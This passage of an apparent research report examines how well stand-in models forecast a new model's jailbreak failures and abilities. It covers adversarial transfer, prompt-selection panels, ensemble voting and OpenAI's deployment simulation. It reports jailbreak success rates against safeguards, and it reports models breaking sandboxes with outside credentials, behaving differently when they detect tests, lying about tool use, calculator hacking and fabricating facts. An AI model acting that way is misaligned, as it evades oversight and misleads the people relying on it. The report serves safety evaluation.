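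Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, consider a tester who knows the target's architecture and training data but not the random choices behind its training. If the tester trains a network with the same architecture and data, the target is in effect another run of the same training process. They argue on theoretical grounds that the final weights from such runs roughly follow the posterior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each setting of the weights is, given the training data. The natural panel is therefore a sample from the posterior.

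Their method draws an approximate sample by training one network in cycles. Each cycle starts with large steps that move the weights to a new region and ends with small, noisy steps, during which the researchers save several copies. The resulting panel contains several copies from each of several loss basins. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the panel matched between 4.3 and 6.0 independently trained networks, which would have taken 2.5 to 3.5 times as much computation to train.

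The next table compares stand-ins that all have the ResNet-50 architecture. Each column gives the percentage success rate on a target network that the team had not used as a stand-in.

| Stand-in | Another ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 56.6 | 29.7 | 16.6 |
| Ghosts of that network | 78.8 | 45.8 | 25.8 |
| Posterior samples | 84.8 | 71.5 | 39.7 |
| Ghosts of the posterior samples | 93.0 | 82.8 | 50.3 |

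Both kinds of alteration helped with every target, and combining them helped most. But success fell sharply when the target had a different architecture, as a future model might. Independently trained networks can also do better than altered copies, given enough training computation. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, Gubri and colleagues compared their panel with one that had four independently trained networks per architecture and four times as much training. The independent panel did better on all five unseen architectures under one limit on how the image could change, and worse on all five under another.

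### Why copies from one basin can be enough

These successes are compatible with the earlier finding that copies from one loss basin vary much less than separately trained networks do, because a tester needs less variety to find a weakness that many models share than to find where models differ.

An input can defeat a model because of a general weakness or because of a quirk of that model's weights. Testing it on several altered copies filters out failures that depend on the exact weights, so inputs that defeat every copy are more likely to reflect a general weakness. This can work even if the copies show nothing about the quirks of other models.

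Suppose, as an invented example, that half the variation in how well inputs work on one model comes from general weaknesses and half from the model's own quirks. If a tester averages results from two independent models, general weaknesses account for 67% of the variation in the average. With four models, they account for 80%. If the tester instead uses altered copies of one model, and half of the variation due to quirks is common to all the copies, two copies raise the general share from 50% to 57%. Adding more copies can't raise it above 67%, so even unlimited copies would do no better than two independent models.

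How soon copies from a single region stop being enough seems to depend on the task. On CIFAR-10, the success rate in Gubri and colleagues' experiment rose from 76.6% to 81.6% when training moved to a second region, and then to 87.2% as they collected more copies there. With enough training, a method that collects copies from only one region beat theirs. On ImageNet, that method was not competitive, and most of the improvement came from moving to new regions.

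The ghost networks fit this account less well. They were also trained on ImageNet, yet making the 30 ghosts from three separately trained networks instead of one raised the success rate only from 52.5% to 54.3%. Li and colleagues also found that ghosts disagreed at least as much as separately trained networks did. Some of that disagreement must come from damage, since the ghosts were less accurate, but disturbing a network's signals may also produce more useful variety than adding noise to its weights.

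### Single cases are harder to predict than averages

A panel can be good at finding inputs that transfer on average but still predict poorly whether a particular input will transfer to a particular target. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, tested this by training 100 target networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their starting weights. They used another network of the same kind as a stand-in to make 100 adversarial versions of each of 100 images. An adversarial image fooled 36% of the targets on average.

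The researchers then repeated the process with a second stand-in that differed from the first only in its starting weights. The two stand-ins gave the same result in 80% of cases, but mostly because neither produced an image that fooled the target. When the researchers left out images that fooled no target, agreement fell to 27%. On a stricter test, in which the target also had to give a particular wrong label, agreement fell from 82% to 14%.

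These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The method Katzir and Elovici used produces images that barely cross the boundary between two labels, so a slight difference between networks can undo the effect. An input that makes the stand-in fail by a wide margin should transfer more reliably.

Averages were steadier, at least among networks of the same kind. In a simpler experiment with handwritten digits, the share of targets that each adversarial image fooled had a standard deviation of 0.18 across all the images, but only 0.02 among versions of the same digit. The digit an image came from was therefore a good predictor of how often it would transfer.

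The averages did not carry over to a different kind of model. The same altered images of digits fooled 8% of neural networks and 74% of random forests, which classify by combining many decision trees. How well an image fooled one kind of model correlated only weakly with how well it fooled the other (0.24).

Katzir and Elovici conclude that the threat from transfer is smaller than people think, because an attacker who can't risk a failed attempt won't rely on it. This shouldn't reassure chatbot developers much, because their users can usually try another prompt if one fails.

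### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

The strongest evidence against transfer comes from vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) studied image jailbreaks, which are images that make a model comply with harmful requests, on more than 40 of these models. The researchers could always find an image that worked on the model they attacked, but it had almost no effect on any other model, even one with the same language model or image-processing component.

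The researchers assembled three panels of eight models each and found an image for each panel that worked on all eight models. None of the three images worked on any model outside its panel.

Finding an image that defeated eight models took about as many steps as finding one that defeated a single model. Schaeffer's team suggests that this is because there are so many possible images, about 10 to the power of two million at the size they used, compared with about 10 to the power of 100 possible strings in a well-known kind of text attack. With so many images to choose from, a search can find one that exploits a separate quirk in each of the eight models. An input that defeats several models is good evidence of a general weakness only if it would be hard to find one that exploits a separate quirk in each.

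The image jailbreaks did transfer partially between nearly identical models. The table shows how harmful and useful the answers were, as judged by another AI model, Claude 3 Opus. The targets in the second row started from the same weights as the attacked model and were trained on extra data. The target in the third row was a later checkpoint of the attacked model.

| Target | Without the jailbreak | With the jailbreak |
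|---|---|---|
| The attacked model | not given | about 87.5% |
| Same start, more data | about 15% | 40–60% |
| Same model after three passes through the data instead of one | about 30% | about 40% |

Two more passes through the same training data removed most of the effect. A developer can learn little about the next checkpoint, and even less about the next release, from a failure that depends so closely on the exact weights.

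Schaeffer and colleagues did get strong transfer when they used a panel of eight models that were all highly similar to the target, except when the target had been trained in two stages instead of one. They had no mathematical definition of "highly similar", so a developer could not have used their result to judge in advance whether a panel was similar enough. They also say a better search method might find images that transfer more widely.

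### Choosing text prompts on four models

Text jailbreaks have transferred much more easily. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) wanted a safety test that would stay useful as new models appeared. They used existing automated methods to write a large pool of candidate prompts for 200 harmful goals. They tried these prompts on four development models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, and kept the 500 that worked on the most models.

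The selected prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on ten models not used to select them, compared with 53.1% for 500 random prompts from the same pool. In a similar test with multi-turn conversations, the figures were 77.5% and 46.0%.

The held-out models included larger and newer relatives of the development models. The prompts succeeded 93.8% of the time on Llama 3.1 70B, 90.2% on Gemma 2 27B and 97.4% on Gemma 3 12B. In a second test, they succeeded more than 60% of the time on each of 13 models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

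The prompts still transferred when the development panel had no models from the target's family. When the team removed both Llama models from the panel and chose the prompts again, success on Llama 3.1 70B fell by only 0.2 points. Removing the Gemma model lowered success on the two larger Gemmas by 1.6 and 0.6 points.

The one exception among the ten models was a version of Llama 3 whose developers had added circuit breakers, a new kind of safeguard that disrupts the model's internal activations when it starts to produce something harmful. The selected prompts worked on it only 7.0% of the time, which puts the average for the other nine at about 90%. The second test did not include this model. A developer who planned to add such a safeguard to the next release would have greatly overestimated how often the prompts would work on it by forecasting from the four development models.

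Choosing the most widely effective prompts also has a cost. Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing them.

| How the team chose the prompts | Average success | Pairs of models it could tell apart | Goals with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.1% | 86.7% | 66.7% |
| By number of development models defeated | 81.8% | 71.1% | 66.9% |
| Best prompts for each goal | 73.3% | 84.4% | 85.4% |
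| One best prompt for each goal, the rest by number of development models defeated | 80.3% | 75.6% | 81.0% |

The prompts that worked on the most development models produced many more failures than random prompts did, but those failures did not cover a wider range of harmful goals. These prompts were also worse at separating safer models from less safe ones, because they worked on almost every model. A developer who wants to know what kinds of harm a new model might assist with would do better to choose the best prompts for each goal, even though this produces fewer failures in total. Combining the two methods covered nearly as many goals as choosing prompts for each goal, with little loss in average success.

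The team chose the prompts for their strength, so the 81.8% is not a forecast of how often a model will fail in ordinary use. The comparison with random selection also doesn't show how much the panel improved on a single model. However, the team reports that success on held-out models rose as they added development models, and that the full panel did better than single models did on average. The result shows transfer to unseen models, some of them newer, but it was not a prediction made before a release, because all the held-out models already existed.

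### How similarity affects transfer

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, supplied the kind of definition that the work on image jailbreaks had lacked. They gave 10,000 harmless prompts to each model and recorded its activations at the end of each prompt, about four-fifths of the way through its layers. For every prompt, they found the 100 other prompts whose activations were closest. If G_A is the full list of these neighbour links in model A and G_B is the list in model B, the similarity of the two models is

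|G_A ∩ G_B| / |G_A ∪ G_B|,

the number of links they share divided by the number of different links in the two lists together. If every prompt has 50 of its 100 neighbours in common, the similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33. Two models with unrelated activations would score about 0.005.

The measure depends only on which prompts are close together, so it ignores differences in how two models arrange the same information. This is useful for comparing retrained siblings, whose refusal directions can be at right angles even though they seem to work in much the same way.

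The team tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 500 million to 70 billion weights. They gave each model 10,329 jailbreak prompts and collected ten answers to each prompt. An AI judge scored every answer from 0 (harmless or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). The team measured a prompt's strength on the first model by its average score there, and counted the prompt as successful on the second model if its highest score there was at least 0.5.

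They then asked how well a prompt's strength on one model predicts its success on another. They took a random prompt that succeeds on the second model and a random one that fails, and measured the chance that the successful prompt was stronger on the first model. Guessing would give 50%. They calculated this for all 380 ordered pairs of models and averaged the two directions for each pair.

No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer. Among models with at least 14 billion weights, transfer rose more steadily with similarity. That is encouraging for larger models, but only six of the 20 were that big, and three of those were versions of Llama with 70 billion weights. The team also chose to measure the layer that best predicted transfer, so the relationship may look somewhat weaker on new models.

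To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions, using three pairs from different families. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model became more likely to work on the model it had imitated, even though they had not used any of that model's answers to harmful requests. Transfer did not always rise in step with similarity, which they attributed to measuring similarity at only one layer.

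Fine-tuning can therefore turn a model into a better stand-in for a particular target, but it requires thousands of the target's answers, which a developer can't get from a model that doesn't exist yet. The similarity measure has the same limitation. At best, a developer could measure how similar each of its past releases was to the one before and assume the next release will follow the pattern.

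### Predicting a new model's failure rate from its neighbours

Outside testers usually can't see a model's activations. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, compared models by their answers instead. They gave 82 models from 24 providers the same prompts and used a separate model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between models i and j is

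D = ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖ / √m,

where μᵢ holds model i's average list for each prompt and m is the number of prompts. The researchers used these distances to place the models on a map with eight dimensions, so that models with similar answers are close together. They could then estimate a new model's overall jailbreak rate from the known rates of the models around it.

A model's position on the map predicted its jailbreak rate about as well with harmless prompts as with the typical category of harmful prompts. This fits with the result from Angell's team, which also links a model's jailbreak failures to how it handles ordinary text.

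The team tested the method on 79 of the models, repeatedly using 50 of them to predict the other 29. The aim was to identify the quarter of models with the highest jailbreak rates. Random guessing would score about 0.25 and a perfect method would score 1. Their combined method scored 0.94 using 50 prompts per new model, about 98% fewer than the 2,622 in the full test.

That figure comes mostly from direct testing. The combined method averages the map's estimate with the new model's own failure rate on the 50 prompts, giving the failure rate 84% of the weight. Adding the map reduced the typical error in the predicted rate by only 0.3 percentage points. With five prompts, when a direct estimate is very noisy, it reduced the error by about five points. The existing models are therefore most useful when a tester can run only a few prompts on the new one.

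Helm and colleagues also made 100 versions of one small Gemma model by changing only its system prompt. The versions' jailbreak rates ranged from 22% to 80%. So a panel can give a misleading forecast for a new model just because the developer tested the panel with different system prompts from the one the new model will have.

Defences also transferred better between nearby models. The team chose an example of a refusal that worked well on one model and placed it before the prompts given to others. The jailbreak rate fell by 32.7 points when the example came from the nearest model on the map, compared with 28.6 when it came from another model by the same provider. The gap was smaller with a second judge (22.1 against 21.2 points). However, these defences also made models refuse many harmless requests.

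A developer could use this method on an early checkpoint of a new model once the checkpoint can answer a few questions, but the method can't forecast the behaviour of a model that has not yet produced any answers. The test divided the models at random instead of by date, so it sometimes used newer models to predict older ones. It is unknown how well the map of today's models would predict next year's.

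### When the panel does not fail

Finding a failure on the panel and finding none are not equally informative. The invented numbers below illustrate how a panel can be quite accurate and still miss many of the new model's failures.

| Result on the panel | New model fails | New model does not fail |
|---|---|---|
| Panel fails on 200 prompts | 160 | 40 |
| Panel does not fail on 800 prompts | 80 | 720 |

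The new model fails on 24% of prompts. It fails on 80% of the prompts that the panel fails on, and on 10% of the prompts that the panel doesn't fail on. There are so many prompts in the second group that they account for a third of the new model's failures.

To work out the real figures, a tester would need to know how often prompts that defeat no panel member defeat a new model. Zhang and colleagues don't report this separately. Their random selection included prompts that had defeated few or none of the development models, but they report only the average success rate for the whole selection. Angell and colleagues also saw strong transfer between some dissimilar models, so a developer can't assume that an unusual new model will be free of the panel's weaknesses.

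A panel also can't show failures that take more ability or persistence than its members have. Adding more models of the same ability won't help, however different they are.

A failure that appears on the panel is easy to check on the new model. The developer can run the same prompt on the first usable checkpoint, and a false alarm wastes only that test. The check is necessary because the panel can be wrong. Nearly all the failures it predicted for the circuit-breaker model were false alarms.

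It is still unknown whether noised copies of a language model would make a useful panel. Altered copies of a single network have worked for image classifiers, but the language-model studies used separately released models, models trained to imitate one another, or one model with different system prompts. A simple test would be to choose one set of jailbreaks using several noised copies of a model and another set of the same size using only the original, then compare how many from each set work on a model released later.

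## Ensembles as a substitute for a more capable model

A panel's members can sometimes do better together than alone, although their abilities still limit the panel. If 50 copies of a model answer a maths question, the most common answer is usually more reliable than a single copy's. Testers might therefore use a group of copies to predict what a stronger model will be able to do. On maths questions with one short answer, this method can predict a slightly larger model's performance much better than assuming it will match the current model's. The method works poorly on other kinds of task, and there is no evidence that it predicts how a stronger model will tend to behave.

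### Better copies close to the original

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, looked for noised copies that outperform the model they came from. They added noise of σ = 0.001 to Qwen2.5 models with 500 million to 32 billion weights, and defined the solution density as

δ(m) = P[s(θ + σε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

where s is the score on a task and m is a margin. If 12 of 500 copies beat the original by at least five points, the estimate of δ(5) is 2.4%.

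The share of copies that matched or beat the original grew with model size. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%.

Part of this growth may only mean that larger models tolerate noise better, as Chen and colleagues found. If noise had no effect, about half the copies would still match or beat the original by luck, so 60% is not much more than harmless noise would produce. Density also grew at larger margins, which is harder to explain by luck.

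The copies also seemed to be specialists. Gan and Isola ranked 500 copies on each of seven tasks and calculated

D = 1 − (average correlation between the rankings on different tasks).

D is 0 if the same copies do best at everything, and about 1 if a copy's rank on one task is unrelated to its rank on the others. D rose with model size, but chance could also produce this pattern. If all of a large model's copies were equally able, chance would decide their ranks and D would be close to 1.

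### Guess, select and vote

Gan and Isola use these copies in a training method called RandOpt. It makes N noised copies (usually 5,000), scores each on 200 practice questions and keeps the best K (usually 50). Each of the K copies then answers every new question, and RandOpt returns the most common answer.

The next table compares the percentage of correct answers from Qwen2.5-3B under RandOpt and three standard methods. PPO and GRPO are forms of reinforcement learning. Evolution strategies, like RandOpt, start from noised copies, but they repeatedly move the weights towards the copies that score best.

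| Task | Original | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10.0 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 55.6 | 58.4 |
| GSM8K | 79.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.1 |
| Short Python programs | 69.5 | 76.3 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 75.9 |
| Classifying chemical reactions | 38.5 | 44.7 | 49.7 | 52.9 | 42.3 |

All four methods used the same amount of training computation, but RandOpt gave 50 answers to each test question and the others gave one. When evolution strategies also gave 50 answers and chose by vote, they overtook RandOpt on Countdown (61.9%) and GSM8K (87.9%).

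Much of the improvement came from formatting. In a separate breakdown of the GSM8K results, which used a strict answer checker, about 60% of RandOpt's gain (19.0 points) came from questions that the original model had solved but written up in the wrong format. The other 12.3 points came from questions that the original model had got wrong.

### The same gains without changing the weights

In October 2026 came a reply from Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*. They reproduced the gains and then altered less and less of the model to see what the gains depended on. Adding noise to just one of the model's layers still produced much of the improvement. They then left every weight alone and added random numbers to the logits:

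ℓ′ = ℓ + σε,

where ε contains one number for each token in the vocabulary. Each voter keeps its own ε for every word it writes and every question it answers, which gives it a lasting preference for some tokens over others. With σ = 0.5, a token that draws 1.3 has its odds multiplied by about 1.9. The rest of the method is the same as RandOpt.

These output biases raised the score of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 63.3% to 81.3%. Weight noise with the same number of copies reached 74.7%. Across 15 combinations of model and reasoning task, the biases did better than weight noise on 13 and came within 0.6 points on the other two. Under RandOpt's original settings, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 comparisons. The biases did better in three of the rest and worse in three, none of them on reasoning tasks.

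Small weight noise may work in much the same way. Dufour and colleagues approximated its effect as a simple shift in the logits, which reproduced 90% of the changes in the model's top token at σ = 0.001 but only 25% at σ = 0.006. This account may therefore not extend to the heavier noise that testers use to look for sandbagging.

Majority voting often worked without altering the model. On Countdown, a majority vote over 50 answers from the unaltered Qwen2.5-3B was right 56.1% of the time, compared with 53.5% for noised copies. Gan and Isola had reported only 12.8% for voting with an unaltered model on the same task, which made the noise look far more important. Differences in how the two teams sampled the answers may explain the gap.

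Selecting the best voters still helped weaker models, but a higher score did not always mean more skill. On the chemistry task, the selected copies of all three Qwen models scored exactly 31.9%, the same score they would get by always naming the most common type of reaction.

### New abilities or more varied attempts

A fixed bias on the output adds no reasoning inside the model. If it produces the same gains as weight noise, those gains don't require copies with new abilities. More varied attempts, selection and voting are enough to explain most of them. Dufour and colleagues accept that some nearby copies may still be better, and they tested language models only up to 7 billion weights.

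A single copy usually scores much better on the questions used to select it than on new ones. In one Countdown experiment, the best copy beat the original by 11 points on the selection questions but by only 2.4 on new ones. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The original model scored 12.2% on Countdown, the best of 1,000 noised copies scored 14.6%, and a vote of the best 20 scored 36.0%. On MATH-500, the best copy scored slightly below the original.

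In one exception, Cendra and colleagues used a guided search instead of random sampling and found a single copy of Qwen2.5-3B that scored 34.5% on new Countdown puzzles, compared with 15.5% for the original. Later searches never found the region containing this copy again, even along the same set of directions. Much better copies can therefore exist, but a tester who samples at random will probably miss them.

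Other research suggests that training can make abilities hard to reach without removing them. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, from May 2026, reports that varying the first token of a model's reasoning usually let it solve more problems within a given number of attempts than raising the sampling temperature, which makes every token more random. The paper's explanation is that post-training suppresses some ways of starting a problem without erasing the strategies that follow.

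Some of a model's blind spots remain however much a tester varies its attempts. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) found that switching at random to a second model widened the range of problems solved, while raising the temperature or rephrasing the prompt did not bring the same improvement. A group of different models may therefore be a better stand-in for a more capable model than many copies of one model.

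### Forecasting the next size up

The table uses figures from Dufour and colleagues for a rough test of how well a vote among 50 versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B predicts the score of a single answer from Qwen2.5-3B, which has twice as many weights. OlympiadBench contains harder competition maths, and the story task is to put five sentences in order.

| Task | 1.5B alone | 1.5B, noised copies | 1.5B, ordinary voting | 3B alone |
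|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 60.4% | 77.9% | 79.2% | 81.0% |
| MATH-500 | 47.3% | 57.3% | 59.3% | 58.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 20.3% | 28.5% | 30.4% | 32.5% |
| Countdown | 12.5% | 33.2% | 24.9% | 13.7% |
| Python programs | 50.0% | 52.1% | 46.2% | 59.8% |
| Story order | 46.7% | 49.7% | 46.9% | 54.7% |
| Chemical reactions | 6.3% | 31.9% | 2.5% | 7.0% |

On the first three tasks, ordinary voting came within about two points of the larger model's score, whereas assuming no change would have been off by 11 to 21 points. For the step from 500 million to 1.5 billion weights, voting was off by 3 to 6 points and assuming no change by 13 to 18. Overall, the noised copies were no better than ordinary voting at forecasting these maths scores.

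Voting worked less well on the other four tasks. It greatly overestimated the larger model on Countdown, barely helped with stories, and was further off than the unaltered model on programs and chemistry. Someone also has to choose the number of voters, and 50 happened to suit this increase in size. A developer would have to find the right number from past pairs of models, separately for each task, and hope it still held for the next pair.

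An ensemble's voting score can also indicate what a single model might score after training. Gan and Isola trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on answers from its 50 selected copies. Giving one answer per question, the model improved from 58.8% to 74.9% on GSM8K, close to the copies' voting score of 76.4%.

### How much training extra answers can replace

The idea of using extra computation to imitate a larger model is older than RandOpt. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023) estimated how much more computation a model would need at inference (when it answers questions) to match one with more training. It covered several techniques, including repeated sampling and searching through possible moves in a game.

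| Kind of task | Training to match | Extra inference needed |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 times as much | 10–100 times |
| Tasks that break into steps | 100 times | 100–1,000 times |
| Answers that are cheap to check, with many tries allowed | 1,000–10,000 times | 100,000–1,000,000 times |

Epoch AI suggested that safety testers could use extra inference to anticipate future abilities, since a hundredfold increase in training compute was roughly the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. It had little confidence in the last row of the table, which extends a trend in programming results to twice the range of the data. In similar maths results, the benefit of more attempts eventually levelled off.

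In newer models, extra inference substitutes for training at a similar rate. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared models whose training compute differed by a factor of ten on a test of graduate-level science. To score 70%, the less trained group needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times the 111,300 needed by the other group. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times. The extra tokens were mainly used for longer reasoning, so the figure doesn't directly apply to voting.

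The more heavily trained models scored higher at every budget, and the gains from extra tokens eventually levelled off in every period studied. The benefit of extra tokens also depended on the task. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had nine times as much training as gpt-oss-20b and gained about five times as much from each extra token on a scientific coding test. Ruiloba Portilla found that larger models tended to have this advantage on harder and longer tasks. Extra inference on a small model may therefore be least informative about the long, difficult tasks on which a successor could be most dangerous.

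### When nobody can check the answer

Repeated attempts are most useful when a tester can recognise a success. A program can check whether an attempted hack worked, so even one success in a million tries reveals an ability. A plan for making a biological weapon has no such quick check. If experts can examine only ten of a model's plans, generating more soon stops helping unless another method can reliably pick out the best ones. Voting also requires a tester to tell which answers agree, which is easy for numbers but hard for plans or essays.

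Even with a perfect checker, a few attempts per problem don't reveal what many would achieve. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts is

1 − average of (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a model solves 10% of problems with one attempt at each. If it has a 10% chance on every problem, 50 attempts at each would solve 99.5% of them. If it always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest, 50 attempts would still solve 10%. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves more generally that testing with n attempts per problem, even on an unlimited number of problems, leaves a range of possible results for more than n attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that repeated attempts can raise success to nearly 100% for jailbreaks as well as maths and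 programming, so the difference between the two cases matters for safety.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) used repeated attempts to forecast progress on a set of very hard maths problems. GPT-5 solved 29% of them in one run and 46% in at least one of 32 runs. Pooling every available run, including those from other developers' models, raised the total to 57%. Epoch AI expected later models to solve many of these problems reliably, and estimated that existing models would solve less than 70% of the set even with unlimited runs.

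In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The two figures are not strictly comparable because Epoch AI had meanwhile corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which generally raised scores (Digital Applied, 2026). But even after allowing for faulty problems, the 2025 estimate put about 20% out of reach, and Fable 5 missed only 13%. It probably solved some problems that the older models would never have solved, however many attempts they had.

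### Ability is not disposition

A vote among copies may approximate a stronger model's skill without approximating its goals. Gan and Isola suggest that copies with added noise might vary in personality as well as skill, but they measured only performance on tasks. A successor's goals and habits depend partly on post-training that copies of the current model haven't had. Dufour and colleagues note that their output-bias method inherits the failure modes of the model it starts from.

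Voting can hide the failures a safety tester is looking for. Suppose each of 50 copies independently has a 20% chance of complying with a harmful request. A majority would comply only about once in two million votes, although at least one copy would almost certainly comply in each vote. A tester studying behaviour therefore learns more by recording every copy's answer than by taking a vote.

Choosing the voters differently doesn't solve this. RandOpt could keep the copies that misbehave most instead of those that score best, and the group would then misbehave more. But the tester would have selected for that misbehavior, so it would not be evidence of whether the developer's next round of training would also make the model misbehave more.

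Awareness of being tested is partly an ability. A tester could show the copies a mixture of real and artificial conversations, ask which are tests, and take a vote. The result might approximate how well a stronger model could tell them apart when asked. It would not show whether the stronger model would consider unprompted whether it was being tested, or behave differently if it concluded it was. None of these studies tried the voting experiment.

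## Forecasts checked against models that were later released

A stand-in has to predict how behaviour changes from one release to the next. In published measurements, the rates of some behaviours differ more than tenfold between models, while others hardly differ. OpenAI has forecast some of these changes before release and checked the forecasts afterwards, but it used the new model itself instead of a stand-in.

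### How much behaviour changes between releases

Anthropic tests whether its Claude models break out of a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate them from other systems. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Mythos 5, tested in a deliberately weakened sandbox, used credentials or files from outside it in 39% of scenarios. The rate for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, was 3.1%, so a forecast based on Mythos 5 would have been more than twelve times too high. Claude Opus 5.5, a September model from a different product line, had a rate of 3.3%, so a forecast based on it would have been almost exact. When a developer has several product lines, its most recent model may be a better baseline than an older one from the same line as the future model.

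Another measure, the share of audit transcripts in which a model seems to treat the audit as a test and to behave differently as a result, rose steadily. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures of 32% for Opus 5 in July, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5 in September, and 43% for Mythos 5.2 in November. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted the latest increase, but not its size. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. It is therefore hard to tell how much of an improvement in tests, such as the sandbox result, would carry over to ordinary use.

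A release can also improve in some ways and get worse in others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the new model was less likely than previous ones to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. But it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

The best record of such changes in real use comes from Williams and colleagues, who measured misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations across four releases. The table shows how many responses per 100,000 contained each kind of disallowed content, as classified by another model.

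| Disallowed content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Graphic violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
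| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Hateful responses more than tripled, then halved, then doubled again. A forecaster who assumed that each rate would keep moving in the direction of its last change would have been right in only 7 of 18 cases over the second and third updates. Chance alone produces some reversals, because a rate that is measured too high once will seem to rise and then fall. Even so, these figures are discouraging for any stand-in built on the assumption that the next update will continue the last one.

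For the typical behaviour, rates varied more from week to week within one release than they changed between neighbouring releases, although the largest changes came between releases. OpenAI adjusted system prompts within releases, which may explain some of the variation. A stand-in for the new model's weights could not predict changes with other causes, such as a new system prompt or a shift in what people ask.

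### Replaying old conversations with the new model

Williams and colleagues call their forecasting method deployment simulation. They pick a random user message from a past conversation with the old model and discard everything after it. The candidate model, which the developer plans to release, then writes the next response. An automated audit searches the new responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model counts instances of familiar kinds.

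If X is the candidate and Y is the old model, the forecast for behaviour c is

r_c(X → Y),

the share of X's responses to Y's old conversations that show the behaviour. After release, the team applies the same graders to X's real conversations and compares the two rates. The simulation covers one response per conversation, since simulating several made no meaningful difference in early experiments.

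The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty or evasion, such as inventing the output of a tool.

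The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The team therefore made the published forecasts without seeing the results, but not entirely before the release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

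OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. According to the summary, the worst errors can be "roughly 10x larger". The table shows some of the better and worse forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses.

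| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Mentioning in its reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

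When a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 84% of cases across the three updates. In 13 of these cases, the team could compare simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the existing tests did so in 7.

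### How the forecasts compared with the old rates

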